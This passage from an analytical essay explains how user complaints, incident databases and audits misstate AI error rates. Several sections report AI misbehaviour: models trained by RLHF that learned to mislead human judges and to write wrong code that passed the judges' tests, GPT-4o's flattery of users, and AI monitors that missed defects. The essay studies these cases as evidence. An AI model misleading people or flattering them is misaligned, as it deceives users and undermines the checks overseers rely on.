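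Reviews of other AI apps have a similar emphasis, though. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (Hossain, Jahan and Shammo, 2026) examined 17,012 reviews of six leading generative AI apps and found that the main obstacles were account problems, advertisements and subscription prices. These apps are not specifically medical, so users' lack of medical knowledge can't be the whole explanation. People may see an app store as the place to complain about the app itself, and a wrong answer as something to sort out in the chat.

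Reviewers do complain about answers when they have something to compare them with. *The Day My Chatbot Changed* (2026), a study of negative reviews of a single chatbot across its versions, found that users often complained that its conversation or memory had got worse since an update. Regular users can readily notice such a change because they have used the earlier version, but they would need a comparison that the app doesn't give them to notice that a dose is wrong.

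Health reviews are therefore consistent with detection bias but aren't strong evidence for it. A better test would be to have doctors mark the wrong answers in a sample of the medical answers behind the reviews, then count how many of the reviewers had complained about them. Until somebody does this, few complaints about a health app's medical advice may mean either that the advice is good or that users can't judge it.

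### What gets into the incident databases

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor both draw on news stories, and Mengesha and colleagues write that such databases tend to over-represent acute, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent diffuse or chronic harms. A single death after a conversation with a chatbot may be reported around the world, while news outlets may not cover an assistant that gives 50,000 people bad tax advice, even if it costs each of them £100, or £5 million in total.

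The emphasis on English also affects comparisons between groups of users. Suppose an assistant makes more mistakes in Swahili than in English. The databases could still contain more of its English mistakes, because the newspapers that the editors read cover more of those. Swahili speakers might be competent to notice the errors and still have almost no effect on the count.

A small number of people submit many of the reports. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, examined a copy of the AI Incident Database from March 2025, which had 962 incidents and 4,743 media reports about them. Anyone can submit a report through a web form, but most submitters had sent only one, while a handful had sent hundreds. The most active submitters were current or former editors of the database. If one of them shifted their attention from self-driving cars to medical chatbots, the mix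 of incidents in the database could change even if the mix of actual incidents stayed the same.

The number of reports per incident ranged from one to 58. Counting incidents is therefore a better way to measure how often AI fails than counting media reports, which would give one well-covered crash as much weight as dozens of less newsworthy failures.

Incidents vary widely in size, but a plain count gives an entry about thousands of users the same weight as an entry about one. Mengesha and colleagues found 12 self-harm entries for 2025. Three of them described many people at once, and an AI model estimated that the 12 together covered between 10,014 and 110,025 instances of harm.

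Many of the incidents also have nothing to do with whether a user can check an answer. Richards and colleagues describe typical entries as ranging from Tesla crashes to deepfake scams. When entries do concern a chatbot's advice, a newspaper reader can often recognise the mistake. In one, a helpline chatbot advised people with eating disorders to diet. A journalist can explain that mistake in a sentence, but would find it much harder to write a story about a slightly wrong dose.

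### Who complains

Groups of users can differ in r as well as in d. Few studies have examined which users report the AI errors they notice, but economists have studied a similar question about fraud.

*To Whom Do Victims of Mass-Market Consumer Fraud Complain?* (Anderson, 2021) used three surveys sponsored by the US Federal Trade Commission in 2005, 2011 and 2017. In about 45% of cases, the victims had complained to someone other than family and friends, usually the seller, the manufacturer or a bank. Only 4.8% of victims complained to a government agency or a Better Business Bureau, a private body that handles consumer complaints. Anyone relying on those two sources would have missed about nine in ten of the victims who complained to someone other than family and friends.

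Something similar may happen with AI errors. A user's objection in the chat is like a customer's complaint to the seller in that the public doesn't see it. If users of one assistant mainly object in the chat while users of another post screenshots on social media, the second assistant will look worse to outsiders even if both groups notice and object to the same number of errors.

The complaint rate also depended on the type of fraud. Among people billed for something they had never agreed to buy, 61% complained, compared with 58% of those who paid for something that never arrived and fewer than 20% of victims of fraudulent computer repairs. A missing parcel is obvious, but a customer may never be sure that a technician did nothing, which makes computer repair close to a credence good. People who are unsure whether they were cheated probably hesitate to accuse anyone, so a low r may go together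 with a low d.

These percentages are closer to r than to d, because survey interviewers can learn about a fraud only if the victim can describe it. But they don't separate the two perfectly. Some of the people who paid for a useless repair may have suspected a problem without being sure of it, and we can't tell from the survey whether they stayed silent out of doubt or because complaining was too much trouble.

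More educated fraud victims were more likely to complain. Age made no significant difference, so the findings don't support the common assumption that older people complain less. Race and ethnicity made no significant difference overall, although Latinos complained somewhat less. These patterns may not carry over to chatbots, because fraud victims have usually lost money and most AI users have not.

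### When low detection and low reporting go together

If educated people both notice more errors and report more of those they notice, the two differences multiply. Take two groups who each receive 100,000 wrong answers, experts who notice 60% of them and novices who notice 15%, and vary only the reporting rates:

| r for experts | r for novices | Experts' reports | Novices' reports | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
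| 2% | 0.5% | 1,200 | 75 | 16 |
| 1% | 1% | 600 | 150 | 4 |
| 0.5% | 2% | 300 | 300 | 1 |

In the top row, experts are four times as likely as novices to notice an error and four times as likely to report one they notice, so they produce 16 times as many reports. Novices might report less often because they distrust their own judgement. A user who half suspects that a legal answer is wrong may assume that she has misunderstood it and not report it.

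The bottom row is also possible. An expert who spots a wrong formula can correct it in ten seconds and may see no point in reporting it. A novice may notice an error only because something went badly wrong, which gives her a strong reason to complain. In this case, the two groups send equal numbers of reports even though the experts notice more errors. The reports would still be about different errors, since novices would mostly report the ones with obvious consequences.

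Educated users aren't necessarily competent in the domain they ask about, so the direction of the bias is hard to predict. A surgeon who asks about inheritance tax may be quick to report any error she notices, but she won't notice many. A bookkeeper who left school at 16 might notice most of them and never report one. A comparison by education would put the surgeon in the group with the better detection rate, even though the bookkeeper is better at detecting errors about inheritance tax.

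Companies can raise r by making it easier to complain, but this has limited effect on the relative gap between groups. Grosz and Raval (2024) studied a redesign of the FTC's website that made its complaint form easier to use. Complaints rose by 28%, with fairly small differences between demographic groups. If a better feedback button increased reports by 28% for both groups in the top row, the totals would be 1,536 and 96, and the ratio would still be 16.

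The additional complaints after the redesign were more often about telemarketing and impostor scams, in which people are less likely to report losing money. An easier form seems to bring in complaints that people previously thought too minor to report. Making a chatbot's errors easier to report could therefore make them seem less serious on average, even if the errors stayed the same.

### Errors that other people report

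Public databases are arguably much less skewed by the user's competence than thumbs-down data, because courts, journalists, researchers and relatives can report errors that the user missed. Almost every invented citation in Charlotin's database is an example. In some of the self-harm cases, the user had died, and wrongful-death lawsuits brought the conversations to public attention. Three of the 12 entries that Mengesha and colleagues found for 2025 came from safety tests, where testers were looking for bad answers and no ordinary user had to notice them.

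The opening example shows how much help of this kind it would take to correct a comparison. Let q be the share of user-missed errors that someone else notices. The share noticed by anyone is then

d + (1 − d) × q

With d at 5% for medical advice, other people would have to catch about 26% of the errors that patients missed for medicine to reach the same 600 reports as coding. To give medicine its proper total of twice as many reports, they would have to catch about 58%. (Both figures assume that nobody else catches coding errors and that other people also report 2% of what they notice.)

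Private conversations seem unlikely to come anywhere near those percentages. A pharmacist can correct the warfarin answer only if the patient mentions it, and a relative usually reads someone's chats only after something terrible has happened. Court filings are unusual because at least two other people receive the document, and one of them wants to find fault with it. Scientific papers and published journalism also have readers who might check them, though few are as motivated as an opposing lawyer.

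Other people's reports are also biased. They over-represent errors in documents that strangers read, and harms serious enough to make relatives or journalists investigate. The argument that a public database depends less on what users know is largely right, and researchers will find far more examples of errors that users missed there than among thumbs-down clicks. But this is no reason to trust a comparison between law and medicine, because a high count for law may reflect only that judges see lawyers' mistakes, while only the user sees the answers to most medical questions.

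## Why falling report counts need not mean fewer errors

Comparing report counts between years has the same weakness as comparing them between domains. Suppose an assistant holds a million conversations in each of two years, and users report 1% of the errors they notice each year. From the first year to the second, the error rate falls from 5% to 4%, and the share of errors that users notice falls from 60% to 30%.

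| | First year | Second year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors | 50,000 | 40,000 | −20% |
| Errors that users notice | 30,000 | 12,000 | −60% |
| Reports | 300 | 120 | −60% |
| Errors that users miss | 20,000 | 28,000 | +40% |

The assistant did improve, but only by a third as much as the reports suggest. Users also accepted 8,000 more wrong answers than the year before. If missed errors do more damage than noticed ones, as in the warfarin example, users could be worse off even though both errors and complaints have fallen.

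Detection rates could fall like this because developers repair the errors that people report, or because they train assistants on people's approval.

### Repairing what users report

If developers fix the errors that users report, the remaining errors will be harder to notice on average, and users will report a smaller share of them the next year.

The size of this effect depends on the spread of d. Suppose that each round of repairs removes a share k × d of the errors with detection probability d, so that the most noticeable errors disappear fastest. A share 1 − k × d of those errors survives, and the mean detection rate becomes

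(E[d] − k × E[d²]) / (1 − k × E[d]) = E[d] − k × Var(d) / (1 − k × E[d])

The mean falls unless every error is equally easy to notice. The table applies this to the earlier example of 50,000 easy errors (d = 0.6) and 50,000 hard ones (d = 0.05), with k = 0.5 and r = 1%. Each round removes 30% of the easy errors and 2.5% of the hard ones.

| Rounds of repair | Easy errors left | Hard errors left | All errors | Mean d | Reports |
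|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50,000 | 50,000 | 100,000 | 33% | 325 |
| 1 | 35,000 | 48,750 | 83,750 | 28% | 234 |
| 5 | 8,400 | 44,100 | 52,500 | 14% | 72 |
| 10 | 1,400 | 38,800 | 40,200 | 7% | 28 |

After ten rounds, reports have fallen by 91% and errors by 60%. The repairs were worth making, but someone who saw only the reports would think the assistant was almost free of errors.

This argument is theoretical, and real repairs may be less selective. A fix for a reported error can also remove errors that nobody reported. For example, if a program crashes because the assistant handles leap years incorrectly, correcting this may also stop it from writing programs that silently give the wrong date. Developers also find errors without help from users. OpenAI, for instance, tests new models on maths and coding problems. A more capable model may also avoid many errors that no user noticed.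 The fall in failures when Potts and Sudhof re-ran old conversations on newer models was probably due in large part to such general improvements.

### Training on human approval

The other route is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train assistants. People rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. They then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If a wrong answer convinces the people who rate it, this process makes similar answers more likely.

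Suppose a rater approves every answer she doesn't think is wrong. If her detection rate is d and her false-alarm rate is a, she approves a wrong answer with probability 1 − d and a correct one with probability 1 − a. Replacing a wrong answer with a correct one then raises the chance of approval by d − a. For the invented expert in the signal detection table, that is 69% − 7%, or 62 percentage points. For the trusting novice, it is only 16% − 7%, or 9 points. In subjects they can't judge, raters are therefore only slightly more likely to approve a correct answer than a wrong one.

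A model can also gain approval if its wrong answers become more convincing, which lowers d. Here d refers to the rater, who may be a paid contractor, but an answer that convinces a rater will often convince a user too.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether this happens. They applied RLHF to two small models and had people judge answers from before and after training. In one task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. They ran this task with two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of such arguments and the other on general preferences between chatbot answers. In the other task, a model wrote a program, and the reward depended on whether the program passed the two simplest tests available.

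The judges were 35 experienced readers and 10 students with Python experience. The readers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage, while the students had ten minutes per program and could run it. Each group judged answers to 250 questions, and judges earned more when they were right.

After RLHF, the judges approved between 6 and 14 percentage points more of the answers, but the answers were hardly more likely to be correct. On questions that the models got wrong both before and after training, the judges rejected fewer of the wrong answers:

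| Task and source of reward | Wrong answers rejected before RLHF | Wrong answers rejected after RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 59% | 35% |
| Questions, general preferences | 53% | 30% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 70% | 52% |

These percentages are roughly detection rates, although a judge who was exactly 50% confident in an answer counted as rejecting it. If complaints had fallen in proportion to these rates, they would have dropped by 26% to 44% with almost no change in the number of errors.

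The judges missed more errors after RLHF because the wrong answers contained fewer signs of error. Before RLHF, the question-answering model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other. Afterward, its arguments were more consistent, and the evidence it made up was more convincing. The judges did not try less, since they used the full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it.

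The programming result matters most for detection bias, because code is supposed to be easy to check. Before the training, wrong programs usually failed the first test a judge wrote. After it, some wrong programs passed every test the judge wrote, and they were also harder to read. In one example, the later program passed all of the judge's tests but only 27% of the task's full set, compared with 58% for the earlier program.

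### How well the experiment has held up

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code behind the original paper's question-answering results. During training, the code cut off the passages so early that 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the remaining text. The reward model was not given the passages, so it could not distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. The model being trained therefore had little chance to learn to answer correctly.

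Chandna and colleagues re-ran one of the two question-answering set-ups with the full passages, a newer model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original it had stayed at about 50%, the level expected from guessing. When they cut the passages again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to that level, so access to the full passages evidently mattered a great deal.

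The new run did not include human judges, so it can't show whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. It also did not include the programming task, where about a third of the problem descriptions had been cut short too, though the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

The original researchers defended their design in a reply published with *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?*, another version of the critique. They wrote that many companies also must cut long texts during training, and that a reward model without the passage simulates human raters without time to read long sources.

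The second point is reasonable, since a rater who can't check a medical answer is much like a reward model without the passage. But the model in the experiment couldn't see most of the passage either, whereas an assistant that answers medical questions has usually learned a lot of medicine, so it has a better chance of winning approval by being right. The experiment is therefore good evidence that training can lower detection rates when a model lacks the information to answer correctly, but weak evidence of how much it lowers them in commercial assistants.

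Later work supports the general mechanism. In *Machine Bullshit* (2025), RLHF raised the share of answers with a perfect rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also made empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and paltering (using true statements to mislead) more common. These increases were smaller on questions about politics, between about 4% and 10%. Vague or literally true statements give readers less to object to, but the ratings don't show how many errors people would have noticed. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) sets out conditions under which people's preferences can push a model towards uncritical agreement. It also studies a way to reduce the effect, so training on approval need not always have this result.

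### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Something similar happened with ChatGPT, which had about 500 million weekly users. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and made it noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

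The update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Before the release, OpenAI's standard tests generally looked good. In a live trial, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Such trials compare users' ratings, their preferences between answers and how much they use each version. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the formal pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the users' approval, despite the testers' impressions, and later called this "the wrong call".

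By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. In its first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, OpenAI wrote that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

An analyst who had only the trial's results would probably have concluded that the new model was better. A user who asks whether to quit her job and is told that her plan is brilliant may click the thumbs-up and discover the problem months later. The expert testers were better placed to notice because they compared the model's behaviour with what OpenAI intended, while a user could judge only whether she liked the answer.

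But the episode doesn't show that user feedback is useless, since OpenAI lists it among the signals it monitored over the weekend when it recognised the problem. Once hundreds of millions of people had access, some of them received flattery too extreme to miss. A subtler change might have lasted longer. Both accounts also come from OpenAI, which published no figures from the trial and called its explanation of the cause an early assessment.

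### When trends are more reliable than levels

Mengesha and colleagues argue that trends in AI harm are more robust than estimates of its level, because stable biases cancel when an analyst compares two periods. The basic formula shows why. With subscripts for the two periods,

reports₂ / reports₁ = (N₂ / N₁) × (e₂ / e₁) × (d₂ / d₁) × (r₂ / r₁)

If d and r stay the same, the last two ratios equal 1. Anyone who knows how N changed can then calculate the change in the error rate without knowing d or r. An analyst who knows that users notice a small but constant share of errors can therefore learn a lot from a trend.

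Mengesha and colleagues add the condition that the measurement protocol stays fixed. That isn't enough for counts of user reports, because users can become worse at noticing errors even if an analyst searches the same database with the same definitions every year. In the example that opened this section, the analyst would conclude that the error rate had fallen by 60% when it had fallen by 20%.

Their case study on self-harm mostly avoids this problem because its main estimate doesn't depend on users' complaints. They estimate that US conversations in which people sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm rose from about 4 million in 2024 to 12 million in 2025. Those in which the chatbot gave a harmful or inadequate response rose from 2.4 million to 4 million, so their share fell from 60% to 33%. The estimate does depend on whether OpenAI rated its models' answers consistently.

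The incident databases show different trends for the same harm. Matching entries rose from two to 12 in the AI Incident Database and from eight to 77 in the OECD's monitor. After the researchers removed duplicates and general news stories from the OECD's entries, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. Reported harm grew by a factor of 1.7, 3, 6 or nearly 10, depending on the source and how the researchers cleaned it. Some of these counts are tiny, so chance could explain part of the disagreement, but the databases clearly did not capture a constant share of the harm.

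### Incidents per unit of AI use

An attempt to measure AI's reliability for insurers shows how much can depend on stable reporting. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) sought an equivalent of road deaths per mile driven. They built an index of incidents from news reports, lawsuits, and figures that OpenAI and Anthropic had published on matters such as banned accounts and removed content. A second index combined user numbers, messages, business spending and the volume of text that models processed.

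From 2023 to 2025, the incident index grew by roughly 100% a year and the usage index by roughly 350%. By 2025, incidents per unit of use had fallen to 19.6% of their 2023 level. This would be a large improvement if people noticed and reported the same share of incidents in both years. The table gives the implied change in the true incident rate under other assumptions:

| Share of incidents noticed and reported in 2025, relative to 2023 | Implied incident rate in 2025, relative to 2023 |
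|---|---|
| Twice as high | 10% |
| The same | 20% |
| Half as high | 39% |
| One-fifth as high | 98% |
| One-tenth as high | 196% |

If the share of errors that users noticed and reported fell by four-fifths, the true error rate barely improved, and if that share fell by nine-tenths, the true rate nearly doubled.

Trout and colleagues acknowledge that press attention can increase the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database, while individual failures may attract less coverage as AI becomes routine. They suspect that this growing underreporting heavily outweighs the effect of attention. The company figures have a different bias, because a company that invests more in detecting violations finds more of them. OpenAI's moderation actions and reports grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025, almost as much as ChatGPT messages, which grew 5.8-fold.

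To test their result, they removed one or two data series at a time. The ratio fell in 44 of the 45 combinations, and it still fell by 69% without the AI Incident Database, the source whose underreporting worries them most. The decline therefore doesn't come only from that source. But the test doesn't rule out changes in reporting in the remaining series. Lawsuits depend on the legal market as well as on harm, and several company figures for 2023 are missing.

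The ratio is also a poor measure of wrong answers in particular, since it mixes harms, misuse and attempts that companies blocked. Usage has almost certainly grown faster than recorded incidents, and AI may well have become more reliable too. But with only three annual data points and no measure of how reporting changed, we can't use the 80% fall to estimate the improvement. Trout and colleagues claim only that the evidence points towards greater reliability.

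### When reports rise and errors fall

Detection and reporting can also improve, which makes a safer assistant look worse. Suppose the error rate again falls from 5% to 4%, but d rises from 0.3 to 0.6. With a million conversations a year and r at 1%, reports rise by 60%, from 150 to 240, although there are 20% fewer errors.

Better AI literacy could increase reports even if errors don't become more common. A user who learns that assistants invent court cases may start looking up the cases they cite and catch errors she would previously have missed. If she merely becomes more suspicious, she will also complain about more correct answers.

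Links to sources can raise d by making answers easier to check. Search results helped participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment, so a link to the ibuprofen leaflet might well have saved the warfarin patient if he had opened it. But a link that only makes the answer look more trustworthy may make him less likely to check, which could lower d.

Press attention can raise both d and r. After a widely read story about a chatbot's dangerous drug advice, a patient who had a bleed last month might reread his conversation and recognise the cause. Another who had already noticed a mistake might now think it worth reporting. Complaints about drug advice would jump in the month of the story, even if the developer had already corrected the fault. Without a random audit of answers from before and after the correction, the developer would have trouble showing that the assistant had improved.

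## Correcting the counts by checking a random sample

An audit estimates the error rate without relying on users to notice or report errors. An auditor draws conversations at random, and a referee (an expert or an AI model) decides whether each one contains an error. A conversation in which the user thanked the assistant is as likely to be sampled as one in which she complained, so neither the detection rate d nor the reporting rate r affects the estimate.

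### Drawing the sample

In the earlier example, an assistant had a million conversations about coding and a million about medical advice. Users filed 600 reports about coding and 100 about medicine, although the assistant erred in 5% of the coding conversations and 10% of the medical ones. An auditor who doesn't know these error rates draws 1,000 conversations at random from each domain and passes them to a referee. The referee should judge each answer before reading the user's reply, because an objection from the user would draw the referee's attention to the errors that users already notice.

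Suppose for now that the referee makes no mistakes and finds 50 errors in coding and 100 in medicine. If p is the share of the n checked conversations that contain an error, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate is approximately

p ± 1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n)

| | Coding | Medical advice |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from users | 600 | 100 |
| Conversations checked | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Errors found | 50 | 100 |
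| Estimated error rate | 5% | 10% |
| 95% confidence interval | 3.6% to 6.4% | 8.1% to 11.9% |

The estimated error rate in medicine is twice the rate in coding, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 2.8 times. So 2,000 checks are enough to show that medicine has the higher error rate, even though the reports make coding look six times worse.

The width of the confidence interval depends on how many conversations the auditor checks and hardly at all on how many took place. A random sample of 1,000 conversations gives about the same precision whether it is drawn from a million or a billion. The auditor needs four times as many checks to halve the width.

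The auditor should sample each domain separately. If medicine made up 5% of all conversations, a random 2,000 from the whole service would include only about 100 medical ones, and the interval for medicine would run from about 4% to 16%. Each group of users being compared also needs its own sample. If the auditor splits the 1,000 medical checks evenly between nurses and lay people, the margin on a 10% error rate in either group grows from 1.9 to 2.6 percentage points. Chat logs don't record who is a nurse, so the company would also have to ask users.

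The audit also measures how much the reports leave out. Coding has an estimated 50,000 errors and 600 reports, so d × r is 1.2%. Medicine has an estimated 100,000 errors and 100 reports, so d × r is 0.1%. The audit shows this twelvefold difference, but it doesn't show whether users missed the medical errors or noticed them and didn't report them.

### Hospital records and voluntary reports

Hospitals have faced the same problem for decades because they traditionally counted patient harm from reports that staff chose to file. *'Global Trigger Tool' Shows That Adverse Events In Hospitals May Be Ten Times Greater* (Classen, Resar and colleagues, 2011) compared those reports with a random sample of 795 records of adult inpatients at three large US hospitals in October 2004.

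Nurses, pharmacists and other trained reviewers searched each record for "triggers", such as an abnormal lab result or the use of an antidote. When they found one, they looked for an adverse event, which the study defined as an unintended injury from medical care that needed further treatment or monitoring, or led to death. A physician then had to confirm the finding.

This review found 354 adverse events. An automated search of discharge codes found 35, and the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded four. None of those four was among the eight deaths, so staff were not saving their reports for the worst cases.

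At one of the hospitals, the record review found 161 events and the voluntary system found none. Anyone who ranked the three hospitals by their reports would have called that hospital the safest, although all three had between 43 and 56 adverse events per 100 admissions.

The low number of reports reflects both d and r, since staff may have noticed many of these injuries without reporting them. The review also misses any injury that nobody wrote down. Everyone who wrote the study was affiliated with the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, which developed the trigger method and helped fund the work. But even if the reviewers counted injuries somewhat generously, that wouldn't explain a gap as large as the one between 354 and four.

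### Set questions about the news

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, and the BBC have audited AI assistants. In the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries checked 2,709 answers from the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, without knowing which assistant had written which answer. Every broadcaster used the same 30 questions, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?"

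The journalists found a significant issue in 45% of the answers. The most common was poor sourcing, such as missing sources or sources that didn't support the claims, which affected 31%. Significant inaccuracies, which could materially mislead a reader, affected 20%. The 20% figure is the better guide to how many answers were wrong, since a correct answer can be badly sourced.

These percentages do not estimate the error rate in real use, because the organisers did not sample users' actual conversations. They started from popular searches and chose the questions that the most broadcasters had covered. They also asked each assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible, which few ordinary users do.

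The overall rate of significant issues depends heavily on the choice of questions. Leaving sourcing aside, 48% of the answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue, compared with 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. If nine in ten users asked the World Cup question and the rest asked about the trade war, the overall rate would be 13%. With the proportions reversed, it would be 44%.

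Set questions are better suited to comparing assistants, because every assistant gets the same ones. They can also track changes over time if the questions stay equally hard. For the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant issue fell from 51% in an earlier round to 37%. But the organisers had to finalise the second set of questions further in advance, so it covered fewer fast-moving stories, which are difficult for assistants. Some of the improvement may therefore come from easier questions.

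Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented a replication in January 2026 with results similar to those from other countries (Markowska (2026), *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości*). The EBU had said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but coverage of an EBU event in July 2026 still gave the 2025 figures (Advanced Television (2026), *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media*). Those figures describe the models of mid-2025, such as GPT-4o, and current assistants may do better or worse.

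### Adding the reports to the audit

A company that audits conversations can still use its reports. It can check every conversation that drew a complaint and a random share of the rest, then weight each checked conversation by the number of conversations it represents.

In this invented example, a clinic's assistant has held 10,000 conversations. Patients objected to an answer in 300 of them. The clinic has doctors check all 300, along with a random tenth of the rest:

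| | Patient objected | Patient did not object |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 300 | 9,700 |
| Conversations checked | 300 | 970 |
| Errors found | 200 | 80 |
| Weight | 1 | 10 |
| Estimated errors | 200 | 800 |

The weighted total is 1,000 errors, or 10% of conversations. Without the weights, the clinic would divide 280 errors by 1,270 checks and get an error rate of 22%. It would also conclude that patients object to 71% of errors (200 out of 280), when they object to only 20% (200 out of 1,000).

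Medical researchers call this mistake verification bias. It arises when doctors check the diagnosis mainly in patients who tested positive, so they find few of the cases the test missed. Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the standard correction in 1983. Cronin and Vickers (2008) illustrate it in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*.

In their example, 500 people have a scan for cancer. The scan is abnormal in 100 of them, of whom 75 have a biopsy and 50 turn out to have cancer. Of the 400 with a normal scan, only 40 have a biopsy, and five have cancer. Among people with a biopsy, the scan seems to catch 50 of 55 cancers, or 91%. But if people without a biopsy have cancer at the same rate as those with a biopsy and the same scan result, there are about 67 cancers among people with abnormal scans and 50 among those with normal ones.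 The scan then catches 67 of 117, or 57%.

The correction assumes that, within each group, the checked cases are like the unchecked ones. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". It is doubtful for biopsies, since a doctor may order one after a normal scan because the patient has worrying symptoms. An auditor who draws conversations at random makes the assumption true, but only for the conversations available to draw. Suppose 30% of users refuse to share their chats, and the assistant errs in 20% of theirs and 10% of everyone else's. The auditor will find an error rate of about 10%, while the true rate is 13%.

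The estimate can also depend on very few cases. Cronin and Vickers show that the corrected figure would be 77% if two of the 40 biopsies after a normal scan had found cancer, and 87% if only one had. They also describe a published study of a test for the virus that causes cervical cancer. The study reported a corrected sensitivity of 100% because it found no missed cases, but a single missed case would have reduced that to 70%. An auditor who checks one in 1,000 of the conversations without complaints has a similar problem, since each extra error found adds 1,000 to the estimated total.

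Checking every complaint does little to make the estimated error rate more precise. The clinic's estimate of 10% has a margin of error of about 1.6 percentage points, and a plain random sample of 1,270 conversations would have done at least as well. But from the extra checks, the clinic learned that a third of the objections were mistaken, and it now has 280 confirmed errors it can fix, compared with about 127 from a plain sample.

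### When the referee makes mistakes

So far the referee has been perfect, but experts miss errors even in answers about their own papers, and AI referees also miss errors or see ones that aren't there. A referee's sensitivity is the share of wrong answers that it marks as wrong, and its specificity is the share of correct answers that it marks as correct. Sensitivity is to the referee what d is to the user. The share of conversations that the referee marks as wrong, called the apparent rate, is

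apparent rate = e × sensitivity + (1 − e) × (1 − specificity)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published the solution for the true rate in 1978:

true rate = (apparent rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies this formula to AI referees. Take medicine, with a true error rate of 10%, and a referee with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.95. It marks 8% of conversations as wrong because they are, and another 4.5% by mistake. The apparent rate is 12.5%, and the formula recovers the truth:

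(0.125 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.075 / 0.75 = 10%

The danger is that the referee may have the same weakness as the users. Suppose the company measured its referee's sensitivity on coding answers, where it really is 0.8, but the referee catches only 40% of medical errors. The apparent rate in medicine is then 4% + 4.5% = 8.5%. If the company still puts 0.8 into the formula, it gets

(0.085 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.75 = 4.7%

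For coding, the same referee and formula correctly give 5%. Coding and medicine would therefore appear about equally reliable in the audit, although medicine has twice as many errors. The company's figures now contain the referee's bias instead of the users'.

The same thing can happen over time. Suppose a new model makes as many medical errors as the old one, but subtler ones, so that the referee's sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.6. The apparent error rate drops from 12.5% to 10.5%. If the auditor still uses the old sensitivity in the formula, the corrected rate drops from 10% to 7.3%, although the true rate is still 10%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that an auditor can reuse the referee's measured sensitivity and specificity on a new model only if the referee judges both models' answers equally well.

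Agreement between reviewers doesn't show that their labels are correct. Potts and Sudhof had two AI models classify 10,000 chats as failed or not, and the failures as visible or invisible. They report that the models agreed in 94% of cases. But if the models had both learned, wrongly, that ibuprofen is safe to take with warfarin, they would agree that a chat giving a patient that advice had not failed.

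The auditor can correct for this by measuring the referee's sensitivity and specificity in each domain, on answers that experts have already judged. This takes a lot of work, because only wrong answers can be used to estimate sensitivity. If 10% of medical answers are wrong, experts have to judge 1,000 to find about 100 errors. If the referee catches 40 of those, its sensitivity could be anywhere from about 0.3 to 0.5. With an apparent error rate of 8.5%, the corrected rate could then be anywhere from 8% to 14%, before the auditor allows for other sources of uncertainty.

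*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) properly accounts for this uncertainty. An AI classifier judged whether items from two reviews of the same scientific paper were similar. It correctly classified 61 of 70 similar pairs (its sensitivity) and 91 of 94 dissimilar pairs (its specificity). Before correcting the classifier's results on 65,704 pairs, the researchers redrew the papers, the sensitivity and the specificity 10,000 times to see how much the result varied. They acknowledge that the correction assumes the classifier is equally accurate across the whole set.

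Other recent attempts to use the formula produced impossible results. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) used the formula to correct an AI judge of film and product recommendations. For films, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero. In *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026), 30 of 35 corrected accuracy scores exceeded 100%. An auditor can see that something is wrong with these results, whereas the 4.7% in the medical example looks reasonable.

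The formula also magnifies errors when the referee is weak, because the denominator approaches zero as the referee's judgments approach guesswork. With a sensitivity of 0.4 and a specificity of 0.7, the denominator is 0.1, so an error of one percentage point in the apparent rate becomes an error of ten percentage points in the corrected rate.

No correction can help if the AI judge finds nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that monitored agents handling customers' transactions and recognised only about a fifth of the known defect patterns. In one batch, it flagged no defects, while human reviewers confirmed 23. For that batch, the formula gives an estimate of zero or less, whatever the judge's sensitivity.

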